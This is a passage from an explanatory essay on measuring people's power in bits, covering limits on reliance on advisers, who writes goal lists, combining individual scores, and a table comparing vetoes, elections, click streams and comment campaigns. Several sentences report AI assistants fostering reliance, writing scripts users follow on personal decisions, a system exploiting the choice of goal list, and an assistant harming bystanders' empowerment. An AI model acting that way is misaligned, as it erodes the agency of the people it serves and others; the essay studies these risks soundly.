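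Oberman found that limiting how much a person relies on an adviser caps how much of their guarantee they can lose, provided the conversation can't loosen the limit. Ending the relationship after a fixed number of exchanges can remove the adviser's reason to build reliance. Neither measure reverses decisions the person has already made on bad advice or restores skills they have lost through disuse. The model leaves out this loss of skill, as well as people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

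The numbers in the example are illustrative. Nobody has measured the rate at which real users come to rely on an assistant in this sense, but there is evidence that some hand over decisions entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower people also became more common over time, though the study couldn't establish why.

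### Whose goals, and which ones

Measures that include goals depend on a list of goals that somebody has to write. The toggle board scores zero because none of the four goals involves toggles. If the list had been "flip toggle 1", "flip toggle 2" and so on, the board would have scored perfectly and the working doors would have been useless. An agency that measures its own service could list only the goals the service already meets. Whoever writes the list therefore has some of the power of an agenda setter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a system trying to increase individual power could exploit the choice of list in the same way.

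Their proofs also assume that the person, the assistant and the observer can all see everything relevant. Citizens often can't tell whether a policy did what they voted for, and a ministry may know more about the result than they do. The calculations also need a model of how people would behave if they had other goals, so the results hold for real people only as far as that model is accurate.

The proofs also cover one person. In an evenly matched election with 50 million voters, a single voter has about an even chance of getting the result they want, whether they prefer the left-wing or the right-wing candidate. With ζ = 1, each voter has log₂ (0.5 + 0.5), or zero bits, of individual power. Yet if all the voters agreed, they could elect either candidate, which is one bit. Heitzig and Potham suggest that researchers could also measure the power of groups by the goals that their members could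 reach together. That seems essential for democratic institutions, since most of what voters can do requires them to act together.

When people don't act together, somebody has to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham add them up in a way that gives priority to those who have least:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

where I is each person's individual power and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the weakest count. With ξ = 1, two people who each have 3 bits score 2 together. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total number of bits is the same, but they score only 0.9. With ξ = 3, nothing that seven others could gain, starting from one bit each, would make up for taking away one person's last bit. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may look extreme, and defend it by comparison with minimal individual rights. The dispute over whether to count households or pounds in choosing a bus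 route thus returns as a dispute over the value of ξ.

Helping one person can harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite experiments in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the simulated environments.

### Five inputs compared

The table below applies these distinctions to inputs from earlier sections. "Bits about goals" means bits about what the people sending the input want. Each row rests on its own assumptions.

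For the veto, residents correctly judge building schemes, which are worth £2 billion to them on average, with a spread of £1 billion. For the setpoint, observers are 99% sure which of the 16 inflation targets the chancellor will pick, and the letter reflects what the chancellor wants. The election is an evenly matched two-candidate race for a US House seat. Only the result matters, and everyone votes for the candidate they prefer.

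The click stream row counts one day of taps in the invented country of 50 million people. It uses a guess that each tap carries 0.004 bits about what the person would want on reflection, like the taps on "accept" in the tracking example. The total is an upper limit because many taps by one person repeat the same wish.

The comment campaign sent 20,000 emails about rules for gas heaters in Los Angeles. Each email could have supported or opposed the rules, but all opposed them, so the board learned only how many had arrived. If any number up to a million was equally likely, that count gave the board about 20 bits. But 15% to 95% of the emails may have been false, so the number of real opponents could have been anywhere from 1,000 to 17,000. Narrowing a million possibilities to that range gives about 6 bits.

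The effects have no common unit, because some are in pounds, some are points on a scale and one is unknown.

| Input | Capacity (bits) | Realised bits | Bits about goals | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on one scheme | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | £8.5 million per scheme, on average |
| Inflation target, one year | 4 | 0.014 | 0.014 | Sets the aim of eight interest-rate meetings |
| Election for one seat | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nearly 50 points on a 100-point scale of how the member votes |
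| Click stream, one day | 10 billion | 10 billion | 40 million at most | Mostly decides which video plays next |
| Mass comment campaign | 20,000 | About 20 | About 6 | Unknown, though the board voted 7–5 as the emails asked |
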